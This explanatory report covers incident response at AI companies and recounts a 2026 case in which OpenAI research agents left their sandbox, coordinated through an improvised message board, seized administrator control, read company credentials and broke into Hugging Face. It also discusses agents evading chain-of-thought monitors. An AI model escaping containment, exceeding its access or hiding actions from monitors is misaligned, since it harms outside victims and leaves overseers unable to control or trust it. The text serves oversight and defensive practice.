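The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI's policy protected what the three said inside the company and would have protected a report to a regulator, but it didn't cover disclosures to an outside researcher. OpenAI could therefore have followed its policy and still discouraged others from raising concerns. A written explanation that the board's safety committee could check would have made the company's account easier to believe. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*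 (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers at the company.

### Whether anyone uses the channels

None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index publishes meaningful data on how its reporting channels work in practice. All nine scored zero on this measure, which covers the outcomes of reports, the length of investigations, the share of anonymous reports and cases of retaliation. Outsiders cannot tell how many safety concerns OpenAI's Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024, receives each year, or whether any has reached the board committee. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so confidentiality is a weak reason for AI companies not to.

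The number of reports alone is hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that staff have few worries or that they are afraid to speak up. It would help to know how many concerns led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked at the company a year later. The Institute also suggests an anonymous staff survey, in which at least 70% should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

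So far, the evidence on what happens after employees raise concerns comes mostly from journalists. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who say that staff took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. People who felt ignored are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to a person familiar with the matter.

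## Detecting incidents and judging their severity

A company may first hear that something has gone wrong from any of several sources. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, lists employees, automated monitoring, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms, often before they know enough to be sure.

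### Where the first warning comes from

Automated monitors check the most activity. Sidhu and colleagues describe how filters on public products screen users' prompts and the model's answers in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine flagged exchanges, and periodic log reviews look for failures that real-time checks can miss.

Agents working inside the company need closer monitoring, because the danger may lie in a long series of actions that each look harmless. OpenAI uses AI models to review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused this monitoring more on employees' use of coding agents than on research. By late October, it was also monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks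 after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In November, OpenAI said it monitored every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

These monitors work best when the agent writes down what it intends, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI expects catching such plans to get harder. The second of its framework's three risk tiers for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

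Security tools monitor logins, permissions and network traffic, so they depend less on what the agent writes. An alert from one of these tools on 19 July 2026 led OpenAI to discover its own agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. But an unusual login doesn't show whether a thief, a careless engineer or an AI agent is using the account.

People notice problems that nobody thought to program a monitor to detect. Employees report odd behaviour in the models they work with, users send support tickets, and outside researchers report flaws, sometimes for a reward known as a bug bounty. Anthropic runs private bounty programmes and has an email address for safety issues, while Microsoft's security portal accepts anonymous reports.

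A warning from a regulator or journalist usually comes late, because the problem is already visible outside the company. An unreleased model has no public users to report problems, so the first outsider to notice may be a victim. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause.

### How often people notice before monitors do

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares how Microsoft detected problems in its AI services and in its other cloud services. Its data include hundreds of thousands of AI-related incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. False alarms were also more common in the AI services, at 11.0% compared with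 3.8%.

In the study, 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service. One monitor raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. A rule like this can't detect a model that responds promptly to every call but gives nonsensical answers, and users often had to report such failures themselves.

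These were reliability problems, such as slow responses and failed deployments, so the 38.3% is not an estimate of the share of safety incidents that a frontier AI company's monitors miss. It also excludes incidents that nobody noticed. The study is still a good reason not to rely on monitors alone, because a tool that measures speed and error rates may not detect an agent going beyond its task.

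### What developers publish about monitoring

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a survey of what 11 developers say about monitoring their models after release. The table shows how many developers described each of five practices.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
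| Monitoring of model outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Employee escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |

About half of the developers described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Amazon has 24-hour security centres and protocols for escalating reports of AI safety incidents. Microsoft requires product teams to have a repeatable process for triaging problems after release, and its response plan provides for extra crisis managers, forensic investigators and communications managers. Cohere says it identifies, tracks and resolves incidents, but gives no operational details. The survey's summary of Meta's framework mentions only assessments before release.

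Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, Sidhu and colleagues rate xAI's bug bounties as vague, although their summary says the company offers them.

The survey doesn't cover training and evaluation, where the Hugging Face incident began, though a few of the documents mention work inside the company. Magic, a small developer of coding models, applies automated detection to its own employees' use. Google DeepMind says it may add automated chain-of-thought monitoring if a model's reasoning becomes good enough to undermine human control. This trigger makes sense only if the company's tests detect that ability in time.

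### From a warning to a severity level

Triage means sorting warnings so that the most urgent get attention first. OpenAI's response plan has procedures for deciding whether an event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Staff would face these decisions if, for example, a monitor reported that an agent under test had logged in to a server its task did not require.

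The responder first checks whether the alert points to a new incident. Someone may have approved the login that triggered it, the monitor may have misread a log, or a colleague may already be handling an alert about the same event. OpenAI says that its plan uses broad definitions suited to operational decisions, and that it analyses separately whether the law requires a report. This division is sensible because an engineer shouldn't have to interpret a Californian statute before stopping an agent.

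If the login looks real and unapproved, the responder judges its severity. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording how many people or systems an incident affects, how often it happens, how long it lasts and how bad the effects are. The responder will know little of this in the first half hour, so the first severity level should reflect what the agent could do with the access it has. If the server holds passwords to other systems, the login is serious even if the agent has done nothing else. Staff can revise the level as they learn more.

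OpenAI has described its severity levels only in outline. In August 2026 it was still developing the triggers for escalation, which were to include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. Including attempts is wise, because an agent that fails to get around a boundary may succeed later. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI planned separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next run. Breaking into an outside server would presumably require immediate containment, while a mild tendency to exaggerate results might only need correcting before the next run.

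The incident should also have a named person responsible for it until it is over. At Microsoft, engineers had to pass many AI incidents from one team to another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large share of incidents that people reported, since a customer can describe a bad answer but rarely knows which component produced it. AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than incidents in other services, though reassignment is probably only one reason.

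The severity level determines whom the owner then informs. For a minor event, this might be only the team running the test. For a severe one, it might include security and safety staff, executives, lawyers and any outside organisation the agent has affected. The company may also tell the public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. It was published with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months.

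### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI published its new escalation rules in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its chain-of-thought monitors now feed a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

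The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue the run. If staff instead had to prove that an agent was doing harm before they could stop it, the run would continue whenever they were unsure, as they usually will be in the first half hour. The rule also protects junior engineers, who can pause an expensive run because the rule requires it, without having to win an argument with the researcher in charge.

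Suppose a pause costs $200,000 in idle computers and would prevent all $20 million of damage from a real incident. Pausing is then cheaper on average whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1%, so a responder who waits until an incident seems likely is asking for far too much evidence. The threshold rises if pauses cost more or prevent only part of the damage, but it would have to reach about 50% before "probably a false alarm" was a good enough reason to carry on.

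OpenAI does not define "conclusively" in its 30-minute rule, and a tired team may be tempted to accept the first innocent explanation. A manager could discourage this by having someone outside the team check a sample of the alerts it closed. The rule also depends on an accurate severity rating, because it applies only when the system pages staff. If the monitor rates a serious event too low, no page goes out and nobody has to prove anything.

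The time limits are also long given how quickly software can act. If notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor flagged it. OpenAI has responded faster at least once. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

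OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what that incident looked like. A replay also can't show whether people would have acted on the alert, and in June on-call staff investigated an early warning and let the evaluation continue.

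### Why most alerts are false

Because serious events are rare, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day alongside the 9 real ones.

The monitor also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless runs, which adds about 1,000 false alerts. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 168 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of harmless runs correctly, because there are about 100,000 harmless runs for every serious one.

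Catching the tenth serious run would hardly change the workload. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alerts but would probably miss more serious runs. The company could instead add a second filter that examines only the runs the monitor has flagged. If this filter dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 8 of the 9 real ones, staff would review only one in twenty of the false alerts but miss one more serious run.

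| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious runs that reach staff | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alerts a day | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 14% |
| Review time a day | 168 hours | Just under 10 hours |

The filter could let two people do the work of 21. It also makes pausing practical whenever staff are unsure. At the costs assumed earlier, pausing for every alert from the monitor alone would not quite be worthwhile, but pausing for every alert that remains after filtering clearly would be.

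In return, one more serious run a day goes unseen by any person. The filter also adds a delay and can't recover the run that the monitor missed. If the filter is an AI model that reads the agent's explanation, a plausible excuse may lead it to dismiss a serious run. Staff could check the filter by reviewing a random tenth of the alerts it dismisses. This would take about 16 hours of staff time a day and find a wrongly dismissed run about once every ten days, which is too slow to stop an incident but enough to show how often the filter is wrong.

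OpenAI's monitoring system works similarly. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of lightweight classifiers that examine a model's internal activity and are designed to miss less, even if that means some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

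OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer clears for further review, which helps it find what that layer missed. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and employees' use of Codex go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI was moving towards reviewing them at least every 30 minutes, because an agent can work for a long time before it finishes a turn.

A company knows only about the serious incidents it has found. To estimate how many its monitors miss, it has to test them on events it already knows about. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

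Reviewers make mistakes too, especially after hundreds of false alerts in a row. Sidhu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many false alarms and missed incidents are tolerable, recording both, and adjusting the monitors regularly and after every major change to the model. They would also let software merge duplicate alerts and rank the rest by priority, but never let it hide high-severity alerts or new types of alert, which may look like noise because nobody has seen them before.

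### Who should judge severity

In the earlier example, an agent logged in to a server that its task did not require. The security team might rate the event as minor because it sees a valid password and no sign of an intruder. The research team knows the login was unnecessary for the task, but it also sees agents under test do strange things every day. The safety team reads the agent's reasoning and finds that the agent had noted the server was off limits. The event looks severe only when someone combines all three observations.

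OpenAI's report describes the same difficulty in recognising new kinds of agent behaviour, which can take several specialist teams. OpenAI has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, so an agent's break-in could fall under two plans, and each team might assume that the other is in charge. In August 2026, OpenAI was still specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

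NDTV Profit reported that by October OpenAI was using separate automated investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for events that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or entering a system without authorisation. Specialised investigators will probably be better at finding the problems they are designed to look for, but someone still has to combine their findings.

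Security teams have the most experience of working on call, but may underrate an event that involves no intruder. Researchers understand the affected run best, but they have the most to lose from a pause. Waiting for every team that judges severity to agree could take longer than the incident. A company could instead let any one team raise the severity level, and require all of them to agree before lowering it. A single incident lead would act on the highest level any team has currently set, so a disagreement would not delay containment.

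This would make some severity levels too high, so the company should count the ones it later lowers and find out which team or monitor set them.

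## Containing, investigating and recovering from an incident

Once staff treat an alert as real, they have to stop the agents involved, save the evidence, find the cause and decide when work can restart. Ordinary cybersecurity has well-tested procedures for this, and *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current American version. Those procedures are mostly designed for intruders, but an AI agent that exceeds its limits is already inside the company's systems, with access the company gave it. If the agent is still in training, it may also learn from the company's response.

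### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI agents on 16 October 2026. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Most of them add agent-specific guidance to ordinary security advice.

| Stage | Practice | What it adds to ordinary cybersecurity response |
|---|---|---|
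| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Expect the company's own agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Score and rehearse events that involve no intruder |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Read the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as machine and network logs |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Treat whatever the agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor |
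| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the model's weights, its intermediate versions and the actions that controls refused |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Avoid teaching the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Share transcripts of what the agent did |
| Report | 9. Government | Explain why the agent acted, as well as what it broke into |
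| Report | 10. The public | Little: publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Much of the first practice is standard, such as giving agents only the access they need and limiting their connections to an approved list. But the agencies tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so closing a forgotten open connection becomes urgent even if a human attacker might never find it. Companies should also write a control policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, and build software to enforce it. The agencies single out two dangers: an agent copying the model's weights, and an agent running the model where nobody monitors it. In either case, a copy could keep working after staff stop the original run.

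For detection, National Law Review lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the machine it runs on and the network. Companies can also plant "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that no agent has any reason to use, so an agent that uses one has strayed outside its limits. An AI monitor has to read what the agent writes, so the agent could mislead it. The agencies therefore want companies to test their monitors by attacking them, and to keep agents away from the logs.

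The "training-safe recovery" described in the seventh practice has no real precedent in cybersecurity. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, finds the answers and earns a high score. If the company fixes the hole but keeps that run in the training data, it rewards the model for getting out. If it penalises every escape that its monitors catch, the model may learn to escape in ways they don't catch. Going back to an earlier saved version solves the first problem but discards all the training since then. The second problem is harder, because a model that has stopped misbehaving can look the same as one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

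Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts in other systems. Those systems keep their own logs, which the agent didn't write. This criticism is fair, although the sixth practice does include revoking any credentials an agent has accessed. His complaint that the guidance neglects victims is only partly fair. The eighth practice includes notifying them, but the document offers little guidance on what a hospital or software firm should do after finding someone else's agent in its network.

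The agencies expect to revise this work. MeriTalk reports that NIST may split the update of its general incident guidance into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed new resources for model developers as an area for future work.

### Stopping a model in training or evaluation

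An unreleased model has no outside customers, so the company can stop it without interrupting anyone else's business, though each step still has some downside for the company itself.

| Step | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents involved | Further actions by those agents | A few unfinished tasks |
| Halt the whole run | The same behaviour by other agents with the same access | Idle computers and a later launch |
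| Isolate systems | Movement to other machines or the internet | Other teams that share the systems lose them too |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of passwords and keys the agent reached | Legitimate software that uses the same keys stops working |
| Lock the weights | Copying or further use of the model | Researchers who rely on the model have to wait |

Stopping one agent is easy, but the others in the run usually have the same model and access, so they may find the same weakness. The agencies therefore want companies to pause similar agents as well. According to The Vanguard USA, companies should also have shutdown policies for failed controls and for monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. Under such a policy, agents stop even if nobody has seen them do anything wrong, because misbehavior would go unnoticed. A company with unreliable monitors would have to halt many harmless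 runs, which gives it a good commercial reason to fix the monitors.

ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop also discussed containment based on authorisation, because disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can reach other services. Responders would identify everything the agent had permission to do and withdraw those permissions wherever they applied. This is much easier if each agent has its own short-lived credentials, as Parnes recommends, because staff can then cancel one agent's access without breaking anything else.

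Locking the weights means blocking everyone, human or agent, from loading or copying the model until a named person allows it. This makes sense if an agent has tried to copy the model, or if a thief may have reached the files. Investigators will probably need the model, so the company should keep a protected copy for them.

### Restricting, rolling back or withdrawing a released model

A company that runs a released model on its own servers can still change or withdraw it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early account of how to do so. It draws on incident response in cybersecurity and other industries, and describes steps ranging from limiting particular users to shutting the model down.

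| Option | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users, features or tools | The harm comes from an identifiable group or function | Honest users lose features, and offenders may return under new names |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The latest update caused the problem | Customers lose improvements, and old flaws come back |
| Withdraw the model | Nothing narrower is enough | Every customer loses the service at once |

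Restrictions are usually the best first step because they are quick and easy to reverse. However, they depend on knowing where the harm comes from. A company that doesn't know may have to withdraw the model while it finds out. A rollback requires an older version that staff have kept in working order, and it doesn't fix any fault that the older version shares.

Withdrawing a model can also cause harm, for example if a clinic uses it to sort urgent messages from patients and has no replacement ready. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers get customers' agreement to these steps in advance. Customers who know they could lose the model for a day can plan for it, and the developer's lawyers have less reason to argue for delay.

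None of these options is enough for a model whose weights the developer has published. O'Brien, Ee and Williams left such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model, share it, and train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the original weights, release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove copies, which would reduce casual use. But it can't delete copies on private machines, and the people who most want a dangerous version have the most reason to keep it.

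A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only through its own servers for some months, so that it could still contain any serious fault it found in that time. If a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them, except that it may not know who has them.

### Who may halt work and who may restart it

In the sixth practice, software stops the affected agents before any human makes a decision. Someone then has to decide how much more to stop. According to FedScoop, if isolating a system could interrupt an essential service, the security team also needs authorisation from someone responsible for that service. This requirement matters much more for a released model than for a training run.

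A company that lets an on-call engineer halt a run alone, as in the invented night-time exercise, could also let the engineer cancel an agent's credentials, lock the weights, and restrict a feature of a released model for a few hours, because staff can reverse all of these steps. Withdrawing the whole model should require approval from two people, such as the incident lead and an on-call executive, because a mistake would harm customers. If no executive answered within 15 minutes, the incident lead could act alone.

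Giving one person this power has risks. An employee who opposes a project could keep halting it, and someone who stole an engineer's account could cause an expensive outage. The company can limit both by recording who ordered each halt and reviewing it the next day.

Restarting is less urgent, so more people can take part. The agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk, and they ask the company to document the decision and the risk it has accepted. "Satisfied" is a weak standard for executives with a launch date to meet, and the technical checks in the seventh practice are more demanding. Before a restart, staff should rebuild from versions of the model and software they have verified. They should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown commands work, and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident. An engineer from outside the affected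 team could sign off on each check, so that executives who wanted to restart early would have to overrule the engineer in writing.

### Saving the evidence

The surest way to clean a machine is to wipe and rebuild it, but this destroys the record of what the agent did. The agencies also advise companies to use single-use infrastructure where possible, but a company that deletes each environment after its task loses the evidence in it. Software therefore has to send the logs somewhere safe while the agent is still working, and responders have to copy what remains before they rebuild.

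Investigators need to save more kinds of evidence after an AI incident than in an ordinary investigation. Training keeps changing a model, so the version that misbehaved may no longer exist a few hours later unless someone saves its weights. Records of blocked actions are also worth saving because they show what the agent tried before it succeeded. Logs should be accurately timestamped, protected against tampering, and complete enough for investigators to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and written reasoning.

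Lawyers writing in National Law Review point out that keeping all these records can conflict with retention schedules and privacy obligations that require companies to delete data. They advise companies to reconcile these rules before an incident. Otherwise, a routine deletion could erase a log that investigators need, or the company could keep custom ​ers' data it had promised to remove.

### Finding the cause

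Because an agent may act differently each time, investigators need to replay an event many times to reproduce it. If the agent misbehaves in 2% of replays, there is a 36% chance that 50 replays will show nothing wrong. Investigators would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Similarly, if 150 replays with a repaired model show no misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour is probably below 2%, which could still mean many incidents a day at a company that runs agents on a large scale. Investigators also need to run the replays in a sealed environment, because the agent could otherwise cause a second incident.

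An incident usually has several causes. If a wrong network setting let an agent out, investigators also need to know why the agent tried to leave, why the monitors missed it or staff dismissed the alert, and why nobody had checked the setting. If the company fixes only the setting, the next agent with the same tendency will look for another way out. The agencies therefore ask that voluntary reports to government focus on the unsanctioned actions and why they happened.

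The agent's written reasoning is often the best clue to why it acted, but it isn't proof. Parnes advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim to test against records it could not alter. The agencies want humans to verify the key facts and models from outside the agent's family to cross-check them. A model from the same family may have the same blind spots, so its agreement would add little. Investigators should also look for similar agents that took part or got past the same controls, because the first one a monitor caught may not have been the first to do so.

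### Telling affected parties and writing the review

Affected parties need early warning because they may have to change passwords and search their own systems. The guidance includes organisations whose systems an agent only passed through to reach another target. Such an organisation may have noticed nothing, or only an odd login it couldn't explain. With a timeline and transcript from the developer, its responders would know which machines to examine. The developer can send a first warning before it knows the cause, and correct the details later.

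The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that, in a review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that notifies that many organisations needs a standard notice, a way to find the right contact at each, and staff to answer their questions.

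The post-incident review should be useful to people who weren't there. At a minimum it needs:

- a timeline of what the agents did and what staff knew at each point;
- the causes, including any failures of management;
- the controls that worked, so that nobody removes them later;
- each planned correction, with a person responsible and a date;
- the remaining risk and the name of whoever accepted it.

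Lawyers may want to restrict who reads an incident report. The guidance doesn't mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A National Law Review article recommends that companies conduct investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate. This protects a company that gets sued, but it can also keep the lessons from engineers who need them. One compromise is to write a factual account for staff, affected parties and evaluators, and put the legal advice in a separate document.

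Reviewers can then replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls stop it. A replay covers only a known incident, so staff should also vary the details, for example by giving the agent a different tool or a different reason to leave its environment.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after agents acted outside their limits. The three main pauses differed in scope.

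| Pause | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and separately its largest planned run | The first pause lasted two weeks; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The pause on training environments lasted several weeks |
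| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |

The August pauses were selective. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a stop to training aimed at deployment, which left room for other research. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a pause based on risk, which allowed lower-risk training to continue. This approach disrupts less work than stopping everything, but it relies on the company's judgment of what is risky, and Anthropic had recently got this wrong. Parnes recounts that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left its test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Halting the external cyber evaluations directly addressed that kind of mistake.

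OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The company's later account of what restarted covers only training and internal use, which suggests that customers kept access to released models throughout.

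The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI tightened security, restricted internet access, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to its maintainers, who released corrected versions.

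This was close to what the seventh practice recommends, which the agencies published two weeks later. OpenAI tested its defences, repaired what failed and told others about weaknesses in shared software. But it judged for itself whether it had met its own condition, and it announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed, so outsiders had no chance to question the decision beforehand.

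OpenAI's summary of the tests also leaves some doubt. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't exclude a route that takes more effort. The Straits Times reports that a day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. For its next pause, OpenAI could name the tests its safeguards must pass and have an outside evaluator confirm the results before training restarts.

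## How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted cybersecurity tests that it had paused after finding that AI agents had taken control of an internal software service. Within a week, agents in the restarted tests got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The 38-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows much of what staff knew at each stage, and therefore what else they could have done.

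### Three warnings before the breach

The first warning came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent in training using an improvised message board. Agents had begun leaving one another messages on an internal service meant for installing software, although OpenAI intended them to work separately. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say what the team did about what it saw. The leaders who handled the next serious event, in July, did not know that the message board existed.

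To act differently, the team would have needed a rule that made unapproved communication between agents reportable even when it did no visible damage, and a manager willing to pause the runs. A pause would have caused fairly little disruption, because OpenAI didn't plan to release these research models. Because the runs continued, the model that later drove most of the attack trained while the message board and internet access were available, a consequence the team may not have foreseen. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to that model.

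On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, since OpenAI dates that discovery to 5 July. Strange network activity can also look like part of the exercise in a test of hacking skills. Stopping the test would have required a presumption in favour of pausing, and the decision would have been much easier if the responders had known what another team saw in May.

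The third warning was harder to miss because the agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the software.

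OpenAI quickly and competently closed the security hole that the agents had used, but did not find out why the agents kept looking for one. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call responders had identified a message board eight days earlier.

Testing resumed on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Agents had regained internet access by the first minutes of 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild. A more cautious restart would have begun with a small batch of agents under close observation. To do that, the leaders would have needed to see the findings from May and June and accept a delay of perhaps a few days.

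### Hugging Face finds the intrusion first

The agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, and had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but it didn't know whose. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model powered the agents, or whether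 that model ran on a provider's servers or was one anybody could download. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and the culprit was still unknown.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Anyone who connected the disclosure with the events of 5 July would have had good reason to check OpenAI's network logs for traffic to Hugging Face. The address of an OpenAI server also turned up in the evidence Hugging Face's investigators collected. If they had already found it by 17 July, one more question from either side might have revealed the link that day. Meanwhile, the tests were still running, and the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems.

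An alert about this second campaign finally led OpenAI to the truth. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity, which responders had no reason yet to connect with Hugging Face. They began halting the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time the agents read 956 secrets from a store of company credentials, including some for the security tool itself, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI has since adopted limits for severe alerts of 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for a decision. If staff had met those limits, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, some 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

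OpenAI moved quickly once it began responding. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

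| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A team notices the message board, about 26 May | Breach begins, 11 July | 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue, 27 June | Breach begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Breach begins, 11 July | 4 days |
| Breach begins, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 UTC on 19 July | Responders begin halting tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
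| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | Public statement, 21 July | 1 day |
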